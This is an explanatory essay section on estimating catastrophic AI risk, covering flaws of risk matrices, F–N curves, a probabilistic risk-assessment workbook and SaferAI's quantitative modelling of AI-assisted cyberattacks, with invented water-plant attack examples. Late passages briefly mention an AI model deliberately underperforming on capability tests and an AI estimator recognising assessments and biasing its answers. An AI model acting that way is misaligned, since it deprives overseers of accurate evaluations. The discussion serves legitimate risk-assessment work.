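The grid below is for an imaginary AI developer. It measures severity in deaths and uses the five likelihood levels suggested at the end of the previous section, which cover all the company's models together.

| Chance per year | 100 to 1,000 deaths | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 | Over 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High: over 1 in 100 | Red | Red | Red | Red |
| Moderate: 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | Yellow | Red | Red | Red |
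| Low: 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | Green | Yellow | Red | Red |
| Very low: 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Green | Green | Yellow | Red |
| Extremely low: under 1 in 100,000 | Green | Green | Green | Yellow |

In the usual colour scheme for a risk matrix, which an article in the *Journal of Petroleum Technology* describes, green means that a risk is "acceptable", yellow means that managers should monitor the risk and reduce it if possible, and red means that they must reduce it.

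Suppose an extortion gang might use one of the company's models to take over a city's water-treatment plant and kill people with contaminated water before engineers noticed. The assessor puts the chance of this during 2027 at 1 in 4,000 and the death toll at 2,000. The likelihood is "low", the toll belongs in the second column, and the cell is yellow. The company therefore adds a filter that it expects to stop three-quarters of such attacks. The estimated chance falls to 1 in 16,000, which is "very low", and the cell turns green. Pickering's *Risk matrices* lists rating a risk again to show that a control works as a common use of a matrix.

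The change of colour is a poor measure of what the filter achieved. If the chance had started at 1 in 1,100 and a better filter had cut it to 1 in 9,000, the company would have prevented about four times as many expected deaths as the actual filter did, but the cell would have stayed yellow. The assessor also had to pick a single death toll. If she thinks anything from 300 to 20,000 deaths is plausible, she could rate the original scenario green, yellow or red.

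Some organisations put a score in each cell as well. Wall (2011), in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, reproduces a US Army example that numbers likelihood from 1 to 5 and consequences from 1 to 4, then gives them weights of 0.4 and 0.6. A catastrophe that will "almost never" happen scores 2.8 (0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 4). A negligible event that is "almost certain" scores 2.6 (0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 1), and both cells are yellow. Wall found no justification for the weights. (His own formula multiplies the two weighted numbers, but the scores in the grid are sums.)

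Wall mainly objects to who chooses the colours. He thinks Kaplan and Garrick's three questions need a fourth, about how the decision maker feels about the outcome. He considers the colours meaningless if anyone other than the decision maker chose them. For a catastrophic AI risk, who the decision maker should be is debatable, since the company colours the grid but the public would suffer most of the deaths.

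### Cox's three conditions

The best-known critique of risk matrices is *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) by the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox, which examines when a matrix's ratings agree with the risks they are meant to represent. Cox measured probability and severity on scales from 0 to 1 and defined risk as their product. A post for project managers on the blog Eight to Late, *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), explains the three conditions Cox thought a matrix should meet.

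- *Weak consistency.* Every risk in a red cell must be larger than every risk in a green cell. The developer's grid passes this test, because its red cells start at one expected death a year and its green cells stop there.
- *Betweenness.* A slight increase in both likelihood and severity must not turn green directly into red. The developer's grid fails. A scenario with a chance just under 1 in 1,000 and a toll just under 1,000 is green, and if both numbers rise slightly it is red.
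- *Consistent colouring.* Equal risks should have equal colours. No grid can fully achieve this, so Cox applies the condition only to red and green. A cell whose risks overlap with both colours has to be yellow.

Risk matrices have rectangular cells, but points of equal risk lie on curves. A risk of 0.2, for example, can be a probability of 0.2 with a severity of 1, 0.4 with 0.5, or 0.8 with 0.25. If a red cell shares an edge with a green one, the equal-risk curve through the middle of that edge slopes downwards, so part of the green cell lies above it and part of the red cell lies below it. Some green risks are then larger than some red ones, which violates weak consistency. Red and green cells therefore can't share an edge in a weakly consistent matrix, so it needs at least three colours.

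No cell in the bottom row or left-hand column can be red either, because the bottom row includes probabilities close to zero and the left-hand column includes severities close to zero. Cox shows that all three conditions together allow only one pattern for a three-colour grid with three rows and three columns. The bottom row and left-hand column are green, the top right-hand cell is red, and the other three cells are yellow. In a four-by-four grid, the bottom row and left-hand column are again green, the four cells at the top right are red, and the other five are yellow.

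Even the permitted pattern ranks some risks in the wrong order. If the three-by-three grid has equal steps, a risk with a probability of 0.3 and a severity of 1 is green, while a risk with 0.35 for both is yellow, even though the first has the larger product of probability and severity (0.30 versus 0.12).

Cox's pattern is awkward for catastrophic AI risk because it makes the cell for the rarest and most severe events green. His severity scale ends at 1, which limits the expected harm of any risk in that cell. The developer's scale has no upper end. Its bottom right-hand cell includes a 1 in 110,000 chance of human extinction, or more than 70,000 expected deaths a year. Yet the company can't colour the cell red without breaking weak consistency, because the cell also includes a one in a trillion chance of an attack that kills 150,000 people. It could solve this by splitting both the row and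 the column into narrower levels, so that the two risks are in different cells.

Many organisations seem not to check the colours in their risk matrices. The *Journal of Petroleum Technology* article found that most of the papers it examined coloured their matrices inconsistently, with some red cells less risky than some yellow ones.

### Very different risks in one cell

A matrix can give the same rating to very different risks, which Cox calls "range compression." In the developer's grid, a cell with limits on all sides covers a factor of ten in likelihood and another in severity, so the expected deaths from two risks in it can differ by a factor of 100. The difference can be much larger in the last column, where severity has no upper limit. A 1 in 90,000 annual chance of an attack that kills 150,000 people amounts to fewer than two expected deaths a year, while a 1 in 11,000 annual chance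 of extinction amounts to more than 700,000. Both risks fall in the same red cell, with "very low" likelihood and "over 100,000" severity.

A risk matrix can't rank two risks in the same cell without more information. Cox concludes that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs, perhaps less than 10%. A matrix can also rank risks in different cells in the wrong order. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats an example from Cox in which an older edition of the US military standard reverses the ranking of two fuel leaks.

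A company needs more than a correct ranking of risks to decide how to spend its money. Suppose a red scenario is expected to cause 20 deaths a year, and halving that number would cost $100 million. A yellow scenario is expected to cause 5 deaths a year, and the company could eliminate it for $1 million. If managers address the red scenario first, they will pay $10 million for each expected annual death they prevent, compared with $200,000 for the yellow one. Cox therefore thinks that organisations cannot allocate resources effectively using only the categories of a matrix.

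### When rarer means worse

Cox's most alarming result concerns risks whose likelihood falls as their severity rises. Vatanpour and colleagues describe his example as a grid with two rows and two columns, on which all the risks lie along the line

frequency = *z* − severity

A risk is "low" if both its frequency and severity are low, "high" if both are high, and "medium" otherwise. The table below uses a *z* of 0.75 and a boundary of 0.5 on each axis.

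| Frequency | Severity | Frequency × severity | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.065 | Medium |
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.110 | Medium |
| 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.141 | Low |
| 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.135 | Low |
| 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.065 | Medium |

The risk at (0.375, 0.375) is more than twice as large as the one with a frequency of 0.10 and a severity of 0.65, but the matrix gives it the lower rating. The same error occurs all along the line, because the product of frequency and severity is largest in the middle, where both are below 0.5, and shrinks towards the ends, where one of them exceeds 0.5. The "low" risks have products between 0.125 and 0.141, and all the "medium" ones are below 0.125. Cox calls such a matrix "worse than useless" because a manager who used it to decide which of two such risks was larger would always be wrong, while a coin toss would be right half the time.

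Vatanpour and colleagues write that "most" of the medium risks in Cox's example are smaller than any low one. In fact, all of them are when *z* is 0.75 or any other value between 0.5 and 1. When *z* is above 1, the middle of the line runs through the "high" cell and the matrix ranks the risks correctly. The reversal therefore depends on where the risks lie on the grid as well as on the negative correlation.

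Such correlations are common in practice. Vatanpour and colleagues point out that risk managers have already worked to make the most serious hazards rare. To test the effect, they used a matrix to rate 12 infections that patients could get from blood transfusions in Canada, with data from 1987 to 1996. Severity and frequency had a correlation of −0.81. Even so, the matrix broadly worked. The Epstein-Barr virus, which it rated medium, had a calculated risk of 90, well above any infection rated low. But the risks of the infections rated low ranged from 0.003 to 3, a factor of a thousand.

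The researchers found a reversal only after they generated four extra data points from a curve fitted to the real ones. Two of these artificial infections were rated medium, although their risks of 0.21 and 0.50 were lower than that of a real virus rated low. The researchers also chose the severity figures by their own judgment, in powers of ten, so the test is rough. Their conclusion that a matrix should inform decisions but not drive them seems right.

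### How green cells add up to red

Now suppose the imaginary developer identifies 40 kinds of target that criminals could attack with its models. For each, it estimates a 1 in 2,000 chance per year of an attack that kills 500 people. All 40 scenarios are green, so the company accepts them. If they are independent, however, the chance of at least one such attack is about 2% a year:

1 − (1 − 1/2,000)⁴⁰ ≈ 0.02

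If an assessor rated "an attack on any of these targets" as one scenario, it would fall in the red cell at the top left. The expected toll is 10 deaths a year, whether or not the attacks are independent.

The matrix does not show this, because it has no rule for combining cells. The international standard on risk assessment techniques, as quoted by Vatanpour and colleagues, lists the lack of such a rule as a limitation and explains that one cannot set a number of low risks as equal to a medium risk. An assessor has to go back to the probabilities and add them.

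The number of scenarios is also partly a matter of choice. The attack on the water plant was yellow, with a chance of 1 in 4,000. The company could split it into attacks by extortion gangs, terrorists, foreign governments and disgruntled employees. If each has a chance of 1 in 16,000, all four are green. This is the same change of colour the company got with the filter, but the city's water is no safer. Splitting needn't be dishonest, since careful analysts tend to split scenarios more finely as they learn more.

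Wilkinson and David (2009) argue in *Back to Basics* that matrices are for comparing risks, not for judging whether a single risk is tolerable, though some industries use them for the latter. As the 40 targets show, whether a 1 in 2,000 chance is tolerable depends on how many other risks the company is taking.

### The case for matrices

People who run risk workshops know most of these objections and use matrices anyway. Julian Talbot (2018) accepts that matrices have many limitations, but values them for keeping a workshop on track, drawing attention to the highest priorities and starting a discussion that can be more useful than the rating itself. For example, a security engineer and a water engineer might both call the attack on the plant "unlikely", then discover when they have to choose a row that one means 1 in 4,000 and the other 1 in 400. If someone records their reasons, a later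 reviewer can see which assumption turned out to be wrong.

The other advantage of risk matrices is speed. A team can sort 200 scenarios in a few days and save detailed modelling for the 20 that look worst. This is reasonable if the team also checks the scenarios it set aside, including the combined risk of those in the green (low-risk) cells.

Julian Talbot also replies that the critics' findings are valid mainly within the scope of their own studies, and that a poorly defined matrix studied apart from its inputs does not reflect real use. This objection is fair for Cox's two-by-two grid, which is cruder than most companies would accept. But a good workshop does not stop a cell from covering a hundredfold range, or 40 small risks from adding up to a large one. Cox also noted that little research had rigorously tested whether matrices improve decisions.

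Risk matrices may not be the clearest way to show risks to other people. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* reports two online experiments, with 2,699 participants in total, in which a matrix was not always better than plain text.

### Better axes and F–N curves

The simplest repair is to use a logarithmic scale on both axes, so that each step multiplies the likelihood or the severity by the same amount. The curves of equal risk then become straight diagonal lines, because

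log(risk) = log(likelihood) + log(severity)

Cells along a diagonal cover the same range of risk, so it makes sense to give them the same colour. The developer's grid does this, although its top and bottom rows and its last column each cover more than a factor of ten. Even logarithmic axes can't eliminate errors at the boundaries. The experiments with 2,699 people also found that labels showing the geometric steps helped participants understand such a matrix.

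Assessors can also mark every cell a scenario might fall in, instead of choosing one. The attack on the water plant would then cover three cells, from 300 to 20,000 deaths, and readers would see that the company didn't know which colour was right. MIT's *AI Priority Risk View* has no cells. It plots the 24 AI risks from the expert survey by their expected severity and the likelihood of significant harm, with a line connecting each risk's positions before and after mitigation. Two almost identical risks appear next to each other, instead of on opposite sides of a boundary.

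*Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025) keeps the grid but derives the warning level from a probabilistic forecast of how severe the hazard or its impact will be. It also includes a consistent way to evaluate the warnings. This evaluation is practical for storms because forecasters can compare many warnings with what happened, but there will be no such record for catastrophic attacks.

An F–N curve goes further by combining all the scenarios. The assessor adds up their yearly frequencies, starting with the deadliest scenario, as in Kaplan and Garrick's risk curve. Each running total shows how often (F) the company should expect an event with at least N deaths. The example below includes the 40 targets, the attack on the water plant before the company added its filter, and two deadlier scenarios.

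| Scenario | Deaths | Frequency per year | Colour in the matrix | Events at least this deadly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic | 5 million | 1 in 500,000 | Yellow | 1 in 500,000 |
| Release of a known pathogen | 50,000 | 1 in 20,000 | Yellow | About 1 in 19,000 |
| Attack on a water plant | 2,000 | 1 in 4,000 | Yellow | About 1 in 3,300 |
| Attacks on 40 kinds of target | 500 each | 1 in 50 in total | All green | About 1 in 49 |

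No scenario in the matrix is red, but the last column of the table shows that the company should expect an attack that kills at least 500 people about once in 49 years. Splitting the 40 targets into 400 would not change that figure, provided the assessor also split the probabilities. The area under the curve is the expected number of deaths per year, about 23. The pandemic accounts for 10 of those, as many as all the attacks on the 40 targets combined, even though it is ten thousand times less frequent.

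An F–N curve needs numbers, and for AI most of them will be rough. If the frequency of the pandemic could be anything from 1 in 5 million to 1 in 50,000, it adds between 1 and 100 deaths a year to the expected toll. The assessor should then draw a band instead of a line, and the band will be widest for the worst disasters. How much of the diagram is unacceptable is a separate question.

### A probabilistic risk assessment for AI

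The most detailed attempt to adapt these methods to AI is the framework by Wisakanto and colleagues, from the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment. Assessors work through the whole process in a spreadsheet, the PRA for AI workbook. They first choose how deep the assessment should go, then record which system they are assessing, how much access they have to it and the period the assessment covers, such as one year or five.

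In the next stage, hazard analysis, assessors work through a taxonomy of the system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, its "affordances" (such as internet access) and the parts of society it could damage. For each item, they hold everything else fixed and ask what harm becomes possible if that item reaches the highest level plausible for the system. They consider harm from both competence, as when a model plans an attack well, and incompetence, as when it misreads a situation in a power station. They then write each danger as a chain of events from the system to the harm.

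Assessors give each scenario one of six severity levels and one of nine likelihood levels. The severity levels start at 1, 20, 700, 40,000, 3.5 million and 500 million deaths, with equivalents for money, jobs and the environment. The steps get larger because the researchers derived them by multiplying successive Fibonacci numbers. Most of the likelihood levels cover a factor of ten. The attack on the water plant would have a severity of 3 and a likelihood of 5. The filter would lower its likelihood to 4.

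The workbook then looks up each pair in a table and returns a risk level from 0 to 9. This table is a risk matrix, so it has some of the same faults. The fifth severity level covers 3.5 million to 500 million deaths, and a likelihood level can span a factor of ten, so two risks in the same cell can differ more than a thousandfold in expected deaths.

If several people work on the assessment, they make their estimates separately, compare their reasons where the estimates differ widely, and use the highest estimate that remains. The workbook also takes the highest risk level among the scenarios in each group, then the highest across all groups, so that minor risks can't dilute a serious one. This is better than averaging, but it ignores the number of scenarios, so forty scenarios at level 5 produce the same result as one.

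The main output is a report card with the highest level for each group, an overall maximum, and a chart of six kinds of damage to society, such as the failure of critical infrastructure. A second output, the "tallied risk matrix", shows how many scenarios are in each cell, so a reader would at least see the 40 together. A reader would need to be careful when adding them up, because the taxonomy deliberately allows categories to overlap, so the same danger may appear twice. The third output is a log of every scenario with the assessors' reasoning.

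The published scales need correcting. An event reaches severity level 4 if it leaves 12 million people unemployed for a year, but level 5 requires only 15,000, presumably a misprint. No likelihood level covers chances between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a trillion. One example meant to help assessors judge probabilities is rolling a double six three times in a row, which the table places between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. The true chance is 1 in 46,656, so an assessor who relied on this example could be wrong by two levels.

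The framework has had limited testing so far. Experts from established risk fields reviewed it, and Wisakanto and colleagues revised it in response to their comments on the workflow and the consistency of estimates. The reviewers particularly liked how it breaks scenarios into steps and documents uncertainty, and they suggested that assessors do calibration exercises before they begin. Wisakanto and colleagues describe the workbook as an alpha version in initial user testing. They leave it to future studies to test whether different assessors reach consistent results, and warn that estimates for unprecedented events may not be perfectly reproducible.

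## Building an estimate from a scenario

Every matrix and F–N curve starts from figures such as the 1 in 4,000 chance of a deadly attack on a water plant. An assessor can reach such a figure by splitting the attack into steps and estimating each one. A reviewer who disagrees can then point to the step that looks wrong, whereas a guess at the overall figure leaves nothing to check. Nuclear engineers have worked this way since the 1970s, and SaferAI, which rates companies' safety frameworks, has now tried it on AI-assisted cyberattacks.

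### Trees and networks

An event tree starts with an initial event and follows its possible consequences forward. Suppose a gang attempts an attack on the water plant once every ten years. The AI model's safeguards fail to stop the gang one time in ten, the gang then gains control of the plant one time in ten, and the engineers miss the problem one time in four:

1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/4 = 1/4,000 a year

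The tree's other branches are useful too. In one, the engineers notice in time, and the city loses its water for a few days but nobody dies. The chance of this outcome is 3 in 4,000 a year.

A fault tree starts with the disaster and works back to its causes. The assessor joins causes with an AND gate if all of them are necessary and with an OR gate if any one is enough. The engineers might miss the problem because an alarm fails (1 in 10) or because they dismiss a working alarm (1 in 6), so the chance that they miss it is:

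1 − (9/10 × 5/6) = 1/4

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first large-scale use of both kinds of tree, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts. The paper warns that these methods suit machines whose possible failures engineers can list in advance, and that listing them is much harder for a general-purpose AI system.

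A Bayesian network is a diagram in which the probability of one event can depend on others. Suppose one gang in ten is highly skilled. Skilled gangs get past the safeguards 55% of the time and, if they do, gain control of the plant 55% of the time. For other gangs, both figures are 5%. The average chance of success at each step, across all gangs, is still 10%. But a gang that has beaten the safeguards is more likely than not to be skilled, so its chance of gaining control is 32.5%. The risk of a deadly attack is therefore about 1 in 1,200 a year, more than three times the first estimate.

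### SaferAI's six steps

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, combine these tools into a six-step procedure. They want it to support statements about an AI model with a given test score, such as "we are 90% confident that the expected annual damage will exceed $1 billion."

Assessors describe each attack scenario by its attacker, victim and type. For cyberattacks, Murray and colleagues use categories that give 560 combinations. They keep a small set, favouring attacks that have been common, look plausible and could become easier with AI.

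Assessors split each scenario into parameters, mainly the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. They then split the chance of success into steps, as in a fault tree. Smaller steps are easier to match with test results, but an assessor who spells out particular routes will miss some that an expert judging the whole attack would have allowed for. Experts may also picture different routes when they estimate different steps, so the combined figure may describe an attack that could never happen.

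*Setting a baseline.* The baseline is the risk when attackers have no AI, or AI that gives them negligible help. Assessors estimate it from past rates and incident reports, and a specialist reviews the result. To test the review, Murray and colleagues gave one reviewer twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the supporting reasons. He objected to all three, which is encouraging, but the test included only one reviewer.

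*Choosing indicators.* An indicator is a measurement of an AI system that gives evidence about a parameter. Murray and colleagues use benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) because anyone can run them cheaply on each new model. They look for benchmarks that researchers trust, that the best models have not yet mastered, and whose tasks resemble the step in question. They then rank the tasks by difficulty.

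Experts estimate each parameter for a situation in which attackers have full access to an AI model and a certain task is the hardest one the model can reliably do. They repeat this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty. Each time, they give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. The experts first answer alone, then discuss their reasons and answer again.

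To combine the experts' answers, a computer fits a probability curve to each one, draws one value for every parameter and calculates the damage. It repeats this many times, and the spread of the results shows how uncertain the total is. In each round, all the values come from the same expert, because someone who expects AI to help attackers a great deal in one respect may well expect it to help in others.

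### Ten million dollars without AI, 36 million with it

In the following invented example, the targets and defences stay the same and only the attackers' use of AI changes. "Attempts" means the total number made by all attackers.

| | Without AI | With AI | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 10 | 15 | 1.5 times |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 2% | 4% | 2 times |
| Damage per success | $50 million | $60 million | 1.2 times |
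| Expected damage a year | $10 million | $36 million | 3.6 times |

AI assistance therefore accounts for $26 million a year, which risk modellers call the uplift. More attempts alone would add $5 million, a higher success rate alone $10 million, and costlier attacks alone $2 million. These add up to $17 million, and the other $9 million arises because the three increases multiply one another. To divide the whole uplift among the three parameters, SaferAI's researchers use a logarithmic scale, which here attributes 54% to the success rate, 32% to the number of attempts and 14% to the damage.

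The $26 million is also the effect of all the AI available to attackers. Murray and colleagues call this "marginal risk", but it is not the risk added by any one developer's AI.

Now suppose that the assessor is unsure about the figures with AI. She is 90% confident that there will be between 7.5 and 30 attempts, that between 1.3% and 12% will succeed, and that each success will cost between $20 million and $180 million. If all three values are at the bottom of their ranges, the expected damage is $2 million a year. If all three are at the top, it is $648 million. Three large errors in the same direction are unlikely if the errors are independent, so a simulation gives a narrower 90% range, from about $7 million to $197 million. (This assumes that each estimate is as likely to be, say, twice too high as twice too low, with errors that follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.)

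The simulated results average about $61 million, not $36 million, because the errors on the high side are larger in dollars. An assessor who multiplies her three best guesses and reports the product as the expected damage will therefore understate it. There is also about an 11% chance that the true figure with AI is below the $10 million baseline, even if the baseline is right.

If the errors always go in the same direction, the 90% range widens to the full $2 million to $648 million. So it matters that SaferAI's simulation takes all the values in a round from one expert. Mixing one expert's number of attempts with another's success rate would make the total look more certain than it is.

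These ranges describe uncertainty about the average yearly damage, not the damage in a particular year. Even if the average is exactly $36 million, about 54% of years will have no successful attempt.

The multiple of 3.6 may be easier to estimate than the $26 million uplift. If the assessor has overestimated the damage per success by a factor of two in both columns, the multiple is still right, but the actual uplift is $13 million.

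### Nine models of cyberattacks

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine scenarios, ranging from fraudulent emails sent by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Others include sabotage of infrastructure and ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock or steal a company's data and then demand money. The researchers measured all harm in dollars a year.

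The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, of whom nine took part. The nine specialists estimated the parameters for only one of the scenarios, ransomware against small businesses. That scenario could require up to 50 estimates from each person, with ranges and reasons. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers instructed an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five specialists with different backgrounds. One human specialist then checked all of its uplift estimates for implausible values. Claude also estimated the small-business scenario, so the researchers could compare its answers with those of the human specialists.

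The indicators were Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from security competitions, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software vulnerabilities. The researchers considered two levels of AI. The first, "state of the art", meant the best results as of October 2025, which were 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. The second was a hypothetical AI that can do every task in both benchmarks. Models have improved since October 2025, so the second level is also worth considering.

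State-of-the-art AI increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase for fraudulent emails sent by amateurs. The AI that had mastered both benchmarks increased expected damage significantly further. Skilled attackers did not consistently gain more or less than amateurs. No single parameter explained the uplift across scenarios, though the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest factor.

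In the remaining two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, state-of-the-art AI reduced the expected damage. Claude's explanation was that AI tools would sometimes mislead attackers or slow them down, with the caveat that a top intelligence service could limit such problems. Murray and colleagues also found that Claude's ranges were often narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's, which lowered the average by cutting off the most expensive possibilities. In the invented example, removing the ranges would lower the average from $61 million to $36 million without making AI any less useful to attackers. The two reductions may therefore be partly an artefact of how Claude expresses uncertainty.

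The ranges are wide. For each scenario, Murray and colleagues plot the middle half of the simulated results. With the human experts' estimates, the average was above this middle half because a few very expensive possibilities raised it. In the invented example, the middle half runs from $18 million to $72 million, so the $61 million average is inside it. A curve of that shape has an average above its middle half only if the top of its 90% range is at least 85 times the bottom. The uncertainty also grew with the AI's abilities in nearly every scenario. The researchers call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

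### Claude's estimates and the experts'

Claude's probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage from a successful attack, were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound because the quantities are multiplied together. If Claude's figures for attackers, attempts and damage were all 70% lower, its total would be less than 3% of the experts' even with the same probability of success (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027). In the actual comparison, the experts expected a much larger increase in total risk than Claude did, in some cases more than ten times as large.

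Eight of the nine risk models depend on Claude's estimates, so Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the published results may be systematically too low. This holds only if the human experts' estimates were more accurate than Claude's, which nobody has the data to check. One expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline, apparently because they overlooked it, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability. Some experts whose estimates were far from the group's average gave suitably wide ranges, but others were confident in theirs. Claude sometimes estimated a lower risk for a more capable AI, although the instructions stated that this AI could also do all the easier tasks.

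Using AI to estimate the risks of AI also has a circularity problem. Jackson and colleagues point out that the estimator has the same kind of design as the systems it is assessing, and that a more capable one might recognise such exercises and bias its answers. The workshop's participants disagreed about the practice. Some distrusted it because it is new and unproven, but there was also strong interest in testing it, because few people understand both AI and the relevant threats. A single risk model can take such a person up to a month of part-time work. The workshop paper suggests a compromise in which AI produces estimates under human supervision. SaferAI did roughly this, but it had only one reviewer for eight risk models, which is very little supervision.

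### Steps that succeed or fail together

The skilled gangs in the water-plant example show how much an assessor can underestimate a risk by treating related steps as independent. Jackson and colleagues think the steps are likely to be related when AI is involved, because an AI model that is good at one part of an attack is probably good at others. They report that most current risk models still assume independence.

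Murray and colleagues address part of this problem by asking experts for the chance of each step given that the previous one has succeeded. Multiplying those probabilities is correct even if the steps are related, provided the experts actually account for the earlier success. In the water-plant example, an expert would have to answer 32.5% for the second step, and giving the overall average of 10% would reintroduce the error.

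SaferAI's researchers also leave out the link between the success rate and the number of attackers, though they note that easier attacks should attract more people. If the higher success rate in the invented example attracted enough new criminals to raise the number of attempts to 25 instead of 15, the expected damage would be $60 million.

The number of pairwise relationships an assessor could model grows quickly with the number of parameters. Five parameters have 10 pairs and ten have 45, and each pair needs evidence that usually doesn't exist. Jackson and colleagues therefore see a practical case for using few parameters. They also report scepticism at the workshop about adding detail when the data are poor, since the detail can make a guess look precise.

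The most serious error affecting every scenario may be in the test scores. If testers fail to bring out an AI model's full abilities, or the model deliberately performs badly, all the estimates will be too low. Murray and colleagues expect that a risk model that included this possibility would be more sensitive to it than to any other parameter.

### From a test score to a successful attack

A competition task has a known solution and a fixed target, and nobody is trying to catch the competitor. Jackson and colleagues regard benchmarks mainly as evidence that an ability exists, not as evidence of how likely criminals are to use it or with what results. They argue that experts partly make up for this weakness, because someone has to work from what testers can measure to what the risk model needs. The workshop's participants broadly agreed that testers should tailor benchmarks to particular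 risk scenarios.

The largest uplift in the nine scenarios was for fraudulent emails, and Claude attributed this to AI's ability to personalise messages and gather information about victims. Neither benchmark tests how well an AI deceives people, which Murray and colleagues list as a limitation. The conclusion is plausible, but it rests on Claude's general knowledge much more than on the test scores.

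Controlled trials that compare how well people do with and without AI would provide better evidence. Murray and colleagues agree, but reply that such trials are expensive and only measure existing systems, and that nobody can run a realistic one with a state's intelligence service. With benchmarks, experts can at least consider an AI that can do tasks no current model can. Trials could still check individual steps in a scenario. If experts predict that AI doubles novices' success at one step and a trial finds no effect, the assessor knows which figure to change.

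The nine risk models also assume that attackers have unrestricted use of the AI. Murray and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that determined users can still get around most safeguards. As safeguards improve, they suggest multiplying by the chance that attackers have access. That factor should apply only to the uplift, because attackers without AI can still attack. In the invented example, if safeguards kept half the attackers from using AI, the expected damage would fall from $36 million to $23 million. Applying the factor to the total would give $18 million, which is too low.

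### Which scenarios get a risk model

SaferAI's researchers preferred types of attack that had been common, partly because estimating a baseline requires data. They also included only scenarios in which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference. That is a sensible use of limited time, but "seven out of nine" is therefore not an estimate of the share of attack types that AI makes worse.

Murray and colleagues accept that their selection favours familiar attacks. They think this may be justified for a forecast of the next 12 months, because new kinds of attack are likely to be a fairly small part of the total in that period. Within a scenario, an assessor can allow for unlisted routes to success by adding a "leak" term to an OR gate, much like Kaplan and Garrick's row for "other" scenarios. SaferAI's researchers set this term to zero for simplicity. A better value is hard to choose because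 the term covers events that nobody has thought of.

Jackson and colleagues suggest that many current methods may give only a lower bound on the total risk, because any set of scenarios is incomplete. The warning about missing scenarios is reasonable, but the total risk could still be lower than the published figures. The estimate for each scenario could be too high, for example because attackers have less access to AI than the researchers assumed.

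The choice of unit matters most for catastrophes. The cyber models estimate an expected loss in dollars, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge that experts find it hard to include very rare, very large losses in such a figure. Suppose one successful attack in 10,000 would cause a chain of failures costing $100 billion. This adds $10 million to the average damage per success, but an expert picturing a typical attack will probably leave it out. With 15 attempts a year and a 4% success rate, the chance of such a disaster is about 1 in 17,000 a year. A policymaker worried about catastrophes needs that probability and can't get it from the average annual loss, which is $36 million without the disaster and $42 million with it. The researchers recommend modelling such extremes separately.

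They have tested the method in depth only on cyberattacks, although they believe it would also work for biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control. Cybercrime is the easiest of these to estimate because it happens constantly, so past rates provide a starting point. Loss of control has no equivalent baseline without AI.

### Defenders who also use AI

In the invented example, defences stayed the same while attackers improved. In reality, companies can use AI to find and repair weaknesses before criminals exploit them. If this lowered the success rate with AI from 4% to 3% and the damage per success from $60 million to $50 million, the expected total would be $22.5 million and the uplift would be $12.5 million, less than half the original uplift.

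Murray and colleagues left out defenders' responses because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster. Even if they are right, that justifies the omission only in a short-term estimate. It matters more for the hypothetical AI that has mastered both benchmarks, because defenders would have time to prepare for it and might be able to use it themselves.

Jackson and colleagues compare SaferAI's proposal with a rival that includes defences from the start. The rival uses one large Bayesian network to estimate whether an AI-enabled threat has crossed a limit at which a government or company should act. An assessor can therefore see how much each defence changes the result. The network's disadvantages are mostly practical. An event that depends on ten yes-or-no conditions can require 1,024 probabilities, one for each combination. A standard network also can't contain loops, so it can't directly represent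 attackers and defenders responding to each other. Assessors could simulate the two sides move by move, but that requires still more parameters. It would be simpler to keep the risk model static and update it often, but the workshop's participants doubted that the field has enough money and people to keep up.

The comparison comes from people with a stake in both methods. Jackson and Raman, who helped develop the network, co-wrote the workshop paper, as did Murray and three others from SaferAI. The paper is a well-informed list of problems, but not an independent test of either approach.

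### Checking and using the results

There is no record of past AI catastrophes to check a risk model against, but records of cybercrime can partly substitute. One of SaferAI's ransomware models predicts a substantial rise in the number of attacks per criminal group once AI has mastered BountyBench. Murray and colleagues expect the rise to be large enough for security companies to notice. If no rise occurs, something in the model is wrong, but a rise would not necessarily be due to AI, because criminals' methods and ransom payments change from year to year anyway.

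Jackson and colleagues also recommend building several risk models with different assumptions and comparing them, as climate scientists do. Agreement between models is reassuring only if they differ substantially, since two that rely on the same benchmarks and the same nine experts could easily be wrong in the same way. Disagreement is also useful because it shows which assumptions matter most.

Different risk models can support the same decision even when their estimates of the risk differ. In the invented example, halving the success rate prevents half the expected damage, while cutting the number of attempts by a third prevents a third of it. Halving the success rate therefore prevents more damage whether the true total is $7 million or $197 million a year, so a company can use the estimate to choose between the two defences if they cost the same. The estimate would be much less useful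 to a regulator with a limit of $50 million a year, because the true total could be far below or far above that limit.

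## Asking experts and forecasters for probabilities

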